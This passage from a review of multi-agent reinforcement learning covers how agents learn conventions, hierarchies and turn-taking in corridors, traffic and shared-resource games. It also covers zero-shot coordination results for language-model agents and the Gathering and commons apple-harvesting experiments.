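These results come from one simple learning method, and the two-agent runs lasted only 1,000 races. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested agents that observed only positions. They write that these agents too could have represented a perfect rotation, but this seems wrong because every race starts from the same positions, so a fixed policy that depends only on position and makes no random choices will produce the same winner each time. The agents with memory are the better test, and they also fell short of a perfect rotation.

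Other learning rules do better. In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019), turn-taking appeared sooner and more often when agents gave losses more weight than gains. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, pairs of people learned to alternate between two routes. A model reproduced this by making each agent's choice depend on what both had done in the previous round.

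### Ownership by first arrival

Agents that meet only once can't take turns, but they can use a visible difference between them to decide who goes. Maynard Smith's "bourgeois" strategy is to play hawk when first to arrive and dove when second. Two agents equally likely to arrive first would again average 8.5 each. Neither would gain by deviating, since the first to arrive would get 7 instead of 10 by yielding, and the second would get −20 instead of 7 by pushing on. De Beule gives the example of male speckled wood butterflies in England, which settle territorial disputes this way.

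The opposite convention, in which the later arrival goes first, is just as stable. De Beule calls it the "anarchist" strategy. Either convention works only if both agents follow it. If a bourgeois agent meets an anarchist, they collide whenever the bourgeois agent arrives first and both yield whenever it arrives second. Each then averages −6.5, far worse than if both always yielded. This can happen when the agents have different training histories.

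De Beule simulated agents that had to learn what "first" and "second" should mean. Each agent kept a score for every combination of signal and action, chose actions with probability proportional to their scores, and added each payoff to the score of the combination it had used. Older scores faded. Agents learning from one another did not always arrive at a shared convention, because some settled on a rule before the others had adopted it. When the simulation kept replacing old agents with new ones, a convention did emerge if the learning settings were favourable. The new agents were still exploring, so they picked up whichever rule was becoming more common and reinforced it.

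Giving the better role to the agent that arrives first is fair only if both are equally likely to be first, because a faster agent would get that role more often. In a symmetrical start like Reddi and Vinnicombe's, neither agent arrives first, so they would need some other signal. A coin toss that both can see would give each an average of 8.5 without either needing memory, provided both learn to read it the same way. A designer could also impose a right of way.

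A further weakness is that if the later arrival simply moves into the crossing, the other agent does better to give way than to collide. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, analyse the same problem for owners of property. In a single encounter, an owner's threat to fight is not credible, because the owner loses more by fighting than by giving up the property. In their mathematical model, respect for owners can spread if challengers can pay a small cost to find out what the owner did when last challenged. It collapses if challengers can find out exactly how often the owner fights, because owners then fight just often enough to deter them and become so alike that checking is no longer worthwhile. These agents choose best responses and do not learn by reinforcement, but any agent that defends its turn by risking a collision would face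 the same problem of making its threat credible.

### Stubbornness between agents with the same interests

Within a single encounter, an agent can also show its determination by refusing to give way. In *Stubborn*, Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky (2023) studied this with two agents that always receive the same reward. The agents must agree on one of two prizes, each worth between 0 and 10, but each agent sees only its own noisy estimates of their values. They get nothing on turns when they disagree, and they keep choosing until they agree or reach the 40-turn limit. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so any standoff comes from differences in their estimates.

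After training, an agent was more likely to give in the longer its partner had insisted, even when its own estimates put its preferred prize 5 points ahead. This makes sense, because a partner that keeps insisting has probably seen a large difference in the other direction. In another version, Rachum and colleagues varied the accuracy of each agent's estimates and told each agent only its own accuracy. They hoped the agents would use insistence to communicate who was better informed, so that the other would yield, but no such convention appeared. The results are preliminary, and the trained agents earned only slightly more than before training.

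### Dominance hierarchies

In larger groups, an agent can base its choice on which opponent it has met. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 groups of six agents to play Chicken in random pairs. Each agent had its own network and observed only a number that identified its opponent. When one agent played hawk and the other played dove, the hawk got 5 and the dove lost 2. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks lost 10 each. The third inequality for a social dilemma fails here because a hawk and a dove get 3 in total, which is more than two doves get.

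Pairs settled into stable roles, with one agent usually playing hawk and the other dove. The agents had no grid and no bodies, so this result does not require the exclusion rule. In the crossing experiment, the rule matters because it lowers the payoff when both agents go straight. In both cases, the unequal roles follow from the payoffs and the way the agents learn.

The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible sets of roles, of which 720, or about 2%, are strict rankings. If each pair had settled its roles independently, almost every group would have had a cycle. The outcome of one pairing must therefore affect others, probably because an agent that learns to play hawk against one opponent becomes more likely to try it against the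 next. The top-ranked agent varied from group to group, with no visible pattern.

The roles depended on agents recognizing each other. The more often Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one, the smaller the difference between the agents in each pair became. A hierarchy could also persist after most of its members were replaced. When the researchers placed two experienced agents with four untrained ones, the newcomers reproduced among themselves a median of 80% of the relationships in the original group, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A newcomer that plays hawk against a veteran that outranks it usually loses 10, so it soon learns the rank attached to its number, and it seems to keep that rank when it meets other newcomers.

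A hierarchy like this prevents most fights, but it is unfair. The agent at the top of a strict ranking earns 5 in nearly every encounter, and the one at the bottom loses 2. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another. This rotation might spread the rewards more evenly over time, but the hierarchy was less stable.

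## Meeting a partner that was trained separately

Which agent learns to go first depends partly on luck early in training, so two pairs that train in the same corridor can end up with opposite roles. The agents in each pair pass each other without trouble. But when an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, they may collide because both learned to go first, or stand still because both learned to yield.

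### Self-play and cross-play

Suppose companies A and B each train a pair of agents for the same one-lane corridor. In A's pair, the agent on the left goes first and the agent on the right yields. B's pair does the opposite. As in the earlier corridor example, an agent earns 10 for going first and 7 for yielding, a collision costs each agent 20, and both get 0 if both wait. The total rewards are:

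| | Right-hand agent from A (yields) | Right-hand agent from B (goes) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand agent from A (goes) | 17 | −40 |
| Left-hand agent from B (yields) | 0 | 17 |

Both companies score 17 in a self-play test, which pairs agents with the partners they trained with. A cross-play test pairs agents that trained separately. Hayler and colleagues average the scores from the two possible combinations, which here gives (−40 + 0)/2, or −20. Neither company could have found this problem by testing its own agents. A shared reward would not prevent it, since both arrangements earn the same total.

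If many companies trained pairs and half settled on each arrangement, two strangers would be compatible half the time and average −1.5. If nine in ten settled on "left goes first", strangers would average about 10.3. A common tendency therefore helps even if nobody agreed on it, but a designer can't count on there being one.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that do well with a partner they have never met, with no communication beforehand and no further training. The designers are allowed to agree in advance on a general learning method but not on anything specific to the game, since a rule like "left goes first" would make the problem trivial.

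One such method, called other-play, requires a policy to treat symmetrical situations alike. The corridor looks the same in a mirror, so an agent has to behave the same way on the left as on the right. That rules out both companies' conventions, so only chance can make the two agents act differently. In a single encounter with the payoffs above, the agents do best if each goes with a probability of 23%, which gives an average total of 3.9. That is much less than 17, but more than strangers with fixed and possibly clashing conventions would get.

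Choosing at random works far better if a clash only wastes a step and the agents can try again, as under hard exclusion. If each agent tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to push or wait, they choose differently half the time, so on average they lose one step before one of them gets through. An agent that tosses coins also gets past a partner that always pushes or always waits, with the same average delay.

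### Language models in a narrow tunnel

Hayler and colleagues tested zero-shot coordination with large language models. Each model worked out its role separately by reading the same description of the rules, instead of learning the games by reinforcement learning. The results therefore don't show what trained corridor agents would do, although both kinds of agent face the same problem of two equally good conventions.

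The main set has nine small cooperative games. In five of them, one player has to signal hidden information to the other, and in two, both players have to pick matching options. The other two are the movement games from earlier, Narrow Tunnel and Brittle Bridge. The tunnel's middle tile holds only one agent, and the bridge collapses if both agents stay on it too long, which brings a penalty of 1,000.

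The models played as text agents or as code agents. A text agent receives the rules and the game's history at every turn and replies with one action. A code agent writes a program for each of the two players before the game starts. Hayler and colleagues treat writing such a pair of programs as the counterpart of one self-play training run. They told the models that their programs would be paired with independently written ones and should aim to do well in those games.

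Five models each wrote six pairs of programs. The best possible score in the tunnel appears to be −5, because the exchange takes six turns and the last turn seems to carry no penalty.

| Model that wrote the program | Score with its own partner program | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −5.33 | −5.67 | −13.33 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.17 | −5.17 | −17.06 |
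| Gemini 3 Pro | −5.00 | −5.00 | −17.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −5.00 | −68.33 | −34.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −36.83 | −36.83 | −26.94 |
| Mean | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 |

The Claude row is the clearest case of the two-by-two problem. Each program got both agents through in the minimum time when it controlled both. When Hayler and colleagues matched the six programs into three pairs, the average fell to −68.33, which is the result if one pair scores −5 and the other two score −100. A score of −100 presumably means that the agents did not get through before the episode ended. Claude must have made the left-hand agent go first in some programs and the right-hand agent in others. In one published example, Claude's program made the agent moving right wait, while GPT-5.2's program gave that agent priority. Both models described their choice as one that an independent partner would also arrive at.

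Gemini and Grok seem to have chosen the same convention every time, so their programs worked with each other's copies and failed only with programs by some of the other models. About a third of DeepSeek's programs got stuck even with their own partners, which accounts for most of the shortfall in the self-play average. The other four models averaged −5.1 in self-play and −20.6 with programs by other models.

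On the bridge, where the best score appears to be −9, the averages are harder to interpret. They were −184.61 in self-play, −86.34 between programs by the same model and −146.85 between models. Self-play was worst because Claude and DeepSeek often wrote programs that made the bridge collapse in self-play. Grok's results show the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners more clearly, with −9.00 in self-play and −172.53 with other models. GPT-5.2 scored −12.84 in self-play and −24.48 with other models. Its published solution has each player wait a random time at the start if both try to enter at once. If its other programs did something similar, they gave up about four turns per crossing but avoided most of the collapses.

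Text agents played the tunnel only against copies of themselves, and did well. Grok scored −5.58 and GPT-5.2 scored −8.92, and at most 2% of episodes ended at −20 or worse, which Hayler and colleagues count as a coordination failure. A text agent can revise its plan after seeing what just happened, while a program can adapt only in ways its author anticipated. Text agents from different companies have not been tested together in the tunnel.

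### Shared written principles

If designers are allowed to agree on a general method in advance, those building language-model agents could agree on a short text to put in every prompt. Hayler and colleagues call such a text a coordination-friendly definition. Their hand-written version tells the model to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, and to check for this by asking whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use and whether the roles it has assigned could be swapped.

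The principles helped most in a game called Cat & Dog. One player sees an animal and the other has to guess it, scoring 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. The first player can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. "Light on means cat" is no better than "light on means dog", so with a stranger it is safest to remove the wall, which guarantees a net score of 5. Code agents from different models averaged −0.51 without the principles and 4.46 with them.

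The tunnel has no such safe option, because someone has to go first and the roles can always be swapped. There the average between different models rose from −21.83 to −15.96, a difference about as large as its margin of error, while the average between programs by the same model fell slightly, from −24.20 to −27.57. Gemini's programs improved from −17.00 to −6.03 with other models, without any failures, and dropped from −5.00 to −5.92 with their own partners. These scores match the average loss of one turn that coin tossing would produce with every kind of partner, so the principles probably led Gemini to replace a fixed role with a random one. Claude's score between its own programs stayed at −68.33, which suggests that it kept its fixed conventions.

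Telling agents not to assume a role can also make them hesitate. Among text agents on the bridge, the principles improved Grok's average from −149.69 to −15.86 but raised its failure rate from 14% to 30%. Nearly all the failures without the principles must have been collapses. The bridge never collapsed when agents had the principles, but sometimes both waited at the edge for the other to step on. This would be an improvement for a pair of cars, since a delay is better than a crash, but it is still a coordination failure.

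Hayler and colleagues also searched for better principles automatically. A language model proposed changes to the text, and the search kept versions that raised cross-play scores in Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge. The result is a single sentence that recommends actions that make sense whichever of several plausible ways the partner interprets what both agents observe. This sentence worked better than the hand-written text for Grok as a text agent, and brought modest gains when programs written by different models played each other.

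Using a stronger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Cat & Dog, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials when allowed to reason at length, but never at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in at most 11% of trials at any setting, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### A kitchen partner that stands in the way

An agent that plays many rounds with the same stranger has time to work out what that stranger does. Researchers call working with an unfamiliar partner ad hoc teamwork. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests it in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two agents fetch ingredients, cook them and deliver the dishes. A correct delivery earns the team 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The kitchen has hard exclusion, so agents that try to enter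 the same cell both stay where they were, and they cannot swap places.

The learners were neural networks that chose each action based on a record of recent play. One kind, trained by algorithm distillation, was trained to imitate records of reinforcement learning agents improving with a partner. The other, a decision-pretrained transformer, was trained to predict what an expert would do. Neither network's weights changed during the test, so any adaptation to a new partner had to come from the record of recent play.

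The training partners were reinforcement learning agents, and the test partners followed hand-written rules. One family of test partners divides the kitchen into territories. Some of its members cooperate normally within their own area, while others are designed to be difficult. A "blocker" stands in a chokepoint and stays put 70% of the time. An "invader" works in the learner's area and causes collisions. Some other test partners do almost nothing, and some pick things up and put them down without finishing a dish.

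The learners did badly with this family. In four of the six kitchens they knew from training, both kinds of learner averaged exactly 0. In the fifth they scored −3.6 and −11.1, and in the sixth 3.5 and 9.4. Even the best score, 9.4, is only about one correct dish every two episodes. Jing and colleagues found almost no improvement over 100 episodes with the same partner. Neither longer records nor showing the learner its partner's last action consistently helped.

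With the most capable family of partners, the learners scored 40 in four kitchens. An agent that moved at random scored between 35 and 40 with the same partners in those kitchens, so the partner was doing nearly all the work.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from blocking, because Jing and colleagues report one average for the whole territory family, which combines blockers and invaders with idle and cooperative partners. Collisions carry no penalty, and the negative scores probably come from delivering the wrong dish. A learner that couldn't cook the right recipe would fail with any partner that needed help, whether or not the partner stood in its way.

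In one unfamiliar kitchen, the learners themselves seem to have hindered their partners. The room measures only 5 × 4 cells, and its pot is at the bottom instead of at the top as in training. With the most capable partners, which could cook and deliver alone, a random agent scored 17.9, but the two learners scored 3.3 and 2.3. The learners may have put the wrong ingredients in the pot. They may also have stood where they had to stand in training to use the pot and counters, whereas an agent that moves at random soon leaves any cell it occupies.

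### Learning to yield from people

A robot that meets a person at a doorway has not trained with that person. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people demonstrated what the robot should do. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of good behaviour and infers a reward that would explain them.

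Kathuria and colleagues used a photo-realistic simulator in which a robot and a simulated person approached a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and the person never backed off. They collected 15 demonstrations from human experts, covering seven combinations of start and goal positions. A neural network then learned to assign a reward to every point on a map of the area around the doorway. Its inputs were an overhead image, the recent paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The rewards change as the person moves, so a spot beside the door can be the best place to wait at one moment and a poor one later. The robot updated its planned path every 0.2 seconds.

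Because the training examples described paths ten grid points long, a robot that stood still in a demonstration could look as if it were moving. To help the network learn to wait, the researchers marked every pause longer than three seconds as a deliberate stop.

For comparison, they ran Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), a standard method that continually adjusts a robot's velocity to avoid hitting anything nearby. ORCA deadlocked in 10 of the 13 test situations. They also tried ORCA with a rule for backing off. If both parties had moved less than 0.1 metres in ten seconds, the robot returned to its starting point and waited for the person to pass.

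| Method | Approximate success rate | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 23% | Deadlock at the doorway |
| ORCA with back-off rule | 82% | The starting point was in the person's way |
| Learned from demonstrations | 92% | The robot got stuck in unfamiliar positions |

The back-off rule was also slow, because it takes effect only after a deadlock. In situations that required yielding, it took the robot about 30 seconds longer than the learned method and delayed the person by about 20 seconds. The learned method still used ORCA to move, so its advantage came from choosing where and when to wait. A version of the learned method trained without smoothing the reward between neighbouring points on the map succeeded only about 82% of the time.

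This is good evidence that a robot can learn to avoid deadlock from a few examples, without anyone writing a rule for it. But the simulated person always had priority, so the robot never had to decide who should yield. Real people sometimes stop and wave a robot through. A robot that had learned only to wait might then keep waiting, and neither would go through the door.

### Drivers of unknown cooperativeness

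On a street narrowed by parked cars, either driver may yield. In an interview with the engineering publication Tech Briefs, Christoph Killing described an earlier simulation study at Carnegie Mellon University that used multi-agent reinforcement learning to train cars for this situation. The cars could not communicate, and no traffic rule gave either priority.

At the start of each episode, each car drew a random cooperativeness value between 0 and 0.5. A car with a value of 0 earned reward only for its own speed. A car with a value of 0.5 earned the same reward whichever car made progress first. One reward that fits this description would be (1 − c) times the car's own speed plus c times the other's speed, where c is its cooperativeness. The cars also received a large penalty for a crash at speed and a small one for running out of time, which discouraged both charging ahead and waiting forever.

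Each car knew its own value but had to infer the other's from its behaviour. A car that drives straight into the narrow section is probably uncooperative, and one that slows down as soon as it sees the parked cars is probably going to wait. The network received several recent observations at once, so it could detect such changes. According to Killing, the policy learned to respond with the opposite action, going when the other car slowed and waiting when it did not. Training with many kinds of partner therefore taught the cars to choose roles when they met, whereas training with a single partner might have taught them only one role.

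At the cooperativeness setting where the tested car did best, the best version got both cars through more than 99% of the time. Performance fell in less favourable pairings, but by less than it did with the alternative methods. The hardest pairings were those in which the two cars were similarly cooperative. Two uncooperative cars both tried to go, and produced manoeuvres that Killing thought passengers would dislike. Two highly cooperative cars were slow and indecisive, because neither had a preference about which went first. The cars could not reverse, so they had few ways out once stuck.

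Real driverless cars have had the same trouble when both yield. Hayler and colleagues describe a video, posted in July 2024 by Jakob Foerster, a member of their team, of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each holding back to let the other through. They point out that such caution works well with human drivers, who usually take the initiative, but leads to deadlock when both cars behave the same way. They modelled the Narrow Tunnel game on this encounter. A single video can't show how often such standoffs happen or how long they usually last.

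The two cars belonged to the same company and probably ran the same software, so their standoff is closer to the problem of two identical policies with nothing to determine which car should yield than to a clash between separately developed conventions. Waymo could find standoffs like this one by testing its cars against copies of themselves. To test whether its cars can pass another company's at the same spot, it would need that company's software, or at least a wide range of simulated cars with unfamiliar policies.

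## Driving rivals off a resource and holding territory

Two agents that meet in a corridor need each other out of the way for only a few steps, but two that gather food from the same supply can each gain from the other's absence for much longer. Most research on shared food supplies uses small grid worlds where agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes others from the game.

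Economists call keeping others away from a resource "exclusion", and some of the research below uses the word that way. This is different from the exclusion rule, because an agent with a beam can keep rivals out of an orchard even where two agents can stand in the same cell.

### Gathering

The founding experiment is the Gathering game, which Leibo and colleagues introduced together with the idea of a sequential social dilemma. Two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back a fixed number of steps after it is taken. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. A hit carries no reward or penalty, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Because the apples always grow back, the agents cannot ruin the supply, and one agent's collecting harms the other only by getting to apples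 first.

How much an agent gains by attacking a rival depends on how scarce the apples are and how long the rival stays away. Suppose apples grow in ten places and an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps. If an apple takes 50 steps to regrow, the ten places supply 0.2 apples per step, which is 0.1 for each of two agents or 0.2 for one alone. If an apple takes only 10 steps to regrow, the supply is one apple per step. Two agents can't pick more than that between them, so an agent that spends five steps driving the other away gains nothing.

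| Apple regrows after | Rival stays away for | Extra apples | Apples missed during the attack | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 5 steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50 steps | 25 steps | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50 steps | 100 steps | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 steps | 100 steps | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independently learning deep Q-networks for 40 million steps under different combinations of regrowth time and removal time. They measured aggressiveness by how often an agent fired while both agents were in the game. Consistent with the pattern in the table, agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a tagged rival stayed away longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always increased it.

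The researchers call the removal time the "cost of conflict". The loser bears this cost and the winner benefits from it, so raising it would not necessarily discourage fighting.

When the researchers measured the payoffs of peaceful and aggressive policies, most of the settings that met the four inequalities were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed is present because an agent that removes a peaceful rival gets all the apples. Fear is present because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents each get some because they tend to take turns removing each other.

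### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, the other game in the same study, two agents called wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance of the prey gets a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. Hunting together counts as cooperation and hunting alone as defection. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the partner could be further away and still share in it. Either the wolves found each other first and then chased the prey, or one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

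Depending on the settings, the payoffs in Wolfpack matched the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. A theory based only on payoffs would not predict this difference, because both games have versions with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Their explanation is that a larger network helps agents learn whichever policy is harder. In Gathering, aggression is harder because the agent has to aim at a moving rival, while a peaceful agent can mostly ignore the rival and pick apples. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because the agent has to keep track of a partner, while hunting alone is easy. This is convincing for these two games, although the experiment compared only two network sizes and did not separately measure how hard each policy is to learn.

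Other changes to the agents had the same effect in both games. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because an attack brings a reward only later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away keeps 78% of its value, but with 0.9 it keeps only 7%. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience defected less. In Gathering, the extra experience helped them more with dodging the beam than with aiming it.

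Later work supports the view that payoffs alone do not determine what agents learn. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built a Stag Hunt on a 5 × 5 grid. Two agents earn 25 each if they stand on the stag's cell together, while an agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1 and one that reaches a plant earns 2. They kept these rewards fixed and varied only whether the agents and the stag started in random places, and whether the stag moved at random or towards the nearest agent.

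In five of the eight versions, the agents learned to hunt together most of the time. In the other three, they almost always settled for plants, earning at most about 4 between them instead of 50. Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to the greater complexity of those worlds, but the number of random elements doesn't fully account for them. One failed version had a single random element, while one successful version had two. In two of the failures, the stag started in a fixed place and moved at random, and the third was a fully random world. The agents in this game must be able to share a cell, because otherwise they couldn't hunt together.

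### The commons experiment

The apples in Gathering always come back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a game in which agents can destroy the supply. Twelve deep Q-learners, each with its own reward of 1 per apple, share a map for episodes of 1,000 steps. An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples are within two cells of its place:

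| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

An agent alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples for the supply to recover. With twelve agents, each has less reason to leave an apple because another may eat it. The agent that takes an apple gets its full benefit, while slower regrowth reduces the supply for all twelve. The agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps with a single hit, without any direct reward or penalty.

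One agent's reward says little about how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures, which many later studies have adopted:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all the agents divided by the number of steps, so it gives the group's harvest per step.
- Equality is 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ), where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i, N is the number of agents, and the first sum runs over all pairs. It equals 1 if everyone earns the same. If one of twelve agents takes everything, it is 1/12.
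- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and a steady harvest that ends at step 500 scores about 250.
- Peace is the average number of agents in the game at any step. If each of twelve agents spends a quarter of the episode removed, peace is 9.

Training went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues call the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, naïvety. The agents began by moving almost at random and gradually learned to head for areas with many apples. Apples were plentiful and firing brought no benefit, so the agents soon stopped firing.

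In the second phase, called tragedy, the agents became so skilled at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples by about halfway through an episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they were acting at random.

The recovery began after about 1,500 episodes. Agents learned that when apples were scarce, removing a rival left more for themselves. They gradually began to fire when apples were less scarce too. Peace declined steadily during this third phase, called maturity, but efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels. By the end, the agents harvested only a little more than beginners who moved at random.

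### Why less peace went with more sustainability

Removing agents reduces how much is eaten. Suppose a well-stocked orchard can regrow 0.9 apples per step, and each agent eats 0.1 per step. Twelve agents eat 1.2, so the stock shrinks, regrowth slows and the orchard eventually dies. If each agent is hit ten times in a 1,000-step episode, it is absent for 250 steps, so on average nine agents are present. They eat 0.9 apples per step, which the orchard can replace. Each agent fires only to get more apples for itself, not to protect the orchard.

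Papers describe this recovery differently. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) say that in the third phase agents harvest in a way that balances immediate reward against preserving the supply. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery to the removal of competitors and says that voluntary restraint plays no part. The original results favour the second account. Peace fell while sustainability rose, and when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability was considerably lower.

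However, disabling the beam affects both how many agents are present and how much time they have to eat, because agents with a beam spend some of their time chasing and aiming. To separate the two effects, one could disable the beam and remove agents at random, at the same rate as the beam did.

Conflict helps the group only up to a point. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to fire. But the group's total harvest was highest when five agents fired and seven did not. Fewer than five did too little to limit harvesting, and with more than five, the extra fighting presumably reduced the total more than the extra protection raised it.

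### What later experiments found

The collapse has replicated well, but the recovery seems to depend on the learning method. Caftory and colleagues reproduced both results using deep Q-networks. They then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is now more common in multi-agent research and adjusts the policy directly using only recent experience. These agents overharvested and never recovered, even with prolonged training and different settings.

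Caftory and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO discards old experience. Once every episode ends in collapse, the agents have no examples of anything better to learn from, whereas deep Q-networks keep a store of past steps. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by giving the PPO agents a similar store.

They also showed that PPO agents can avoid the collapse with a different reward. They trained a reward model on comparisons of whole episodes, so that steps typical of episodes with better group results earned more. In one version, the model learned to give less reward for eating an apple with no neighbours. No one had programmed that rule, which encourages the kind of restraint needed under the regrowth formula.

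Guo and colleagues also found a collapse when they trained PPO agents on their own individual rewards. On an open map like the one in the commons experiment, about one apple remained on average and the return was 67, compared with about 24 apples and a return of 420 when all the agents shared one reward. The beam was available in both cases, so having a weapon does not guarantee the recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw.

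### Holding a territory

An agent that controls part of the map has a reason not to exhaust its apples, because it will eat most of those that grow back there. To test whether agents would learn this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them away from it and harvested without depleting it. The unarmed agents depleted the rest of the map. The armed agent collected more apples than they did.

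The designers gave this one agent its advantage. In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and the researchers varied the map instead. On the first map, walls enclosed several regions with one entrance each. The second was the same except that apples grew closer together in one region, and so regrew faster there. The third had two additional entrances to each region, and the fourth had no interior walls.

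The easier a region was to defend, the more unequal the rewards became. On the maps with single entrances, an agent that learned early to keep others out got ahead of them by taking a large share of the apples. This lead eventually disappeared when the regions were equally rich, but when one region was richer, the other agents never caught up. Learning early gave no such lead on the map with several entrances or the one without walls.

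The Melting Pot suite includes two games based on this idea. In one, a single agent can defend a region full of apples because it has only one entrance. In the other, the region has two entrances, so two agents have to guard one each and trust each other not to take too much. An agent that the beam removes reappears outside and has to get past a defender to return. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents could in principle take turns harvesting, which might produce as many apples with less inequality, but they have never seen agents learn to do this. Their main score wouldn't reward it, since it measures only the average harvest, not how the agents divide it.

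Walls did not help the agents that Guo and colleagues trained on individual rewards. They did help when each agent also gained a little from the others' apples:

| Map | Return with individual rewards | Return when another agent's apple counts as a quarter of one's own | Return with a fully shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 420 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 338 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 342 |

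With individual rewards, the agents exhausted the apples on all three maps. A defensible room therefore protects the apples only if some agent learns to defend it. When each agent's reward included a small share of the others' harvest, the agents did much better on the maps with rooms than on the open one. With a fully shared reward, the open map gave the highest return.

Walls help, possibly because they limit the damage one agent can do. When Guo and colleagues placed a single overharvesting agent among cooperative ones on the open map, the others' rewards fell sharply. On the map with single-entrance rooms, it took more than one such agent to do severe harm, because after emptying one room, an agent had to find its way into the other.

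### Dividing the apples without fighting

Agents can also hold territories without driving anyone away, if they all keep to their own areas. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had two language models write programs for a version of Gathering in which ten agents all ran the same program. Each model revised its program three times, each time after a test. In one condition, the feedback from the test was only the average reward. In the other, it also included efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

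| Program | Apples per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: go to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Q-learner | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown reward only | 3.47 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown all measures | 3.53 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown reward only | 4.58 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown all measures | 4.59 | 0.97 |

The map has about 120 places where apples grow, and each apple regrows after 25 steps, so a group can collect at most about 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's programs came close to this limit. The hand-written program, which never fires, collected just over a quarter of it. Agents that all head for the nearest apple probably often race for the same one and leave other parts of the map unharvested.

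One program, written with access to all the measures, assigns each cell to the agent that can reach it first. Each agent collects the apples in its own area, then waits where one is about to regrow. It leaves only if it has nothing to do there, and it never fires. Another program, written from the reward alone, divides the map into vertical strips, but its agents also shoot at nearby rivals and chase any they have already hit once.

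Gallego argues that this fighting wastes steps that the agents could have spent collecting. That must be true to some extent, but the averages in the two conditions are almost the same, so either the fighting barely reduced collection or few of the programs fought much. There is stronger evidence that dividing up the map works much better than having every agent pursue the nearest apple. Since apples in this game regrow whatever the agents do, the improvement comes from less competition for the same apples, not from conservation.

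The experiment provides weaker evidence about whether selfish agents would respect the borders. Each program's score was the average over ten identical agents, so an attack that moved apples from one agent to another could not raise it. An agent that learned from its own reward might still do better by invading. Gallego also kept the regrowth and removal times fixed, so the experiment did not test the original finding about scarcity.

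The Q-learner had the highest sustainability score, 508, although it collected only about a sixth as many apples as Gemini's best programs. This shows a weakness in the measure. It records when agents collect apples, so a group that collects very few throughout the episode will score well.

### Painted walls in Melting Pot

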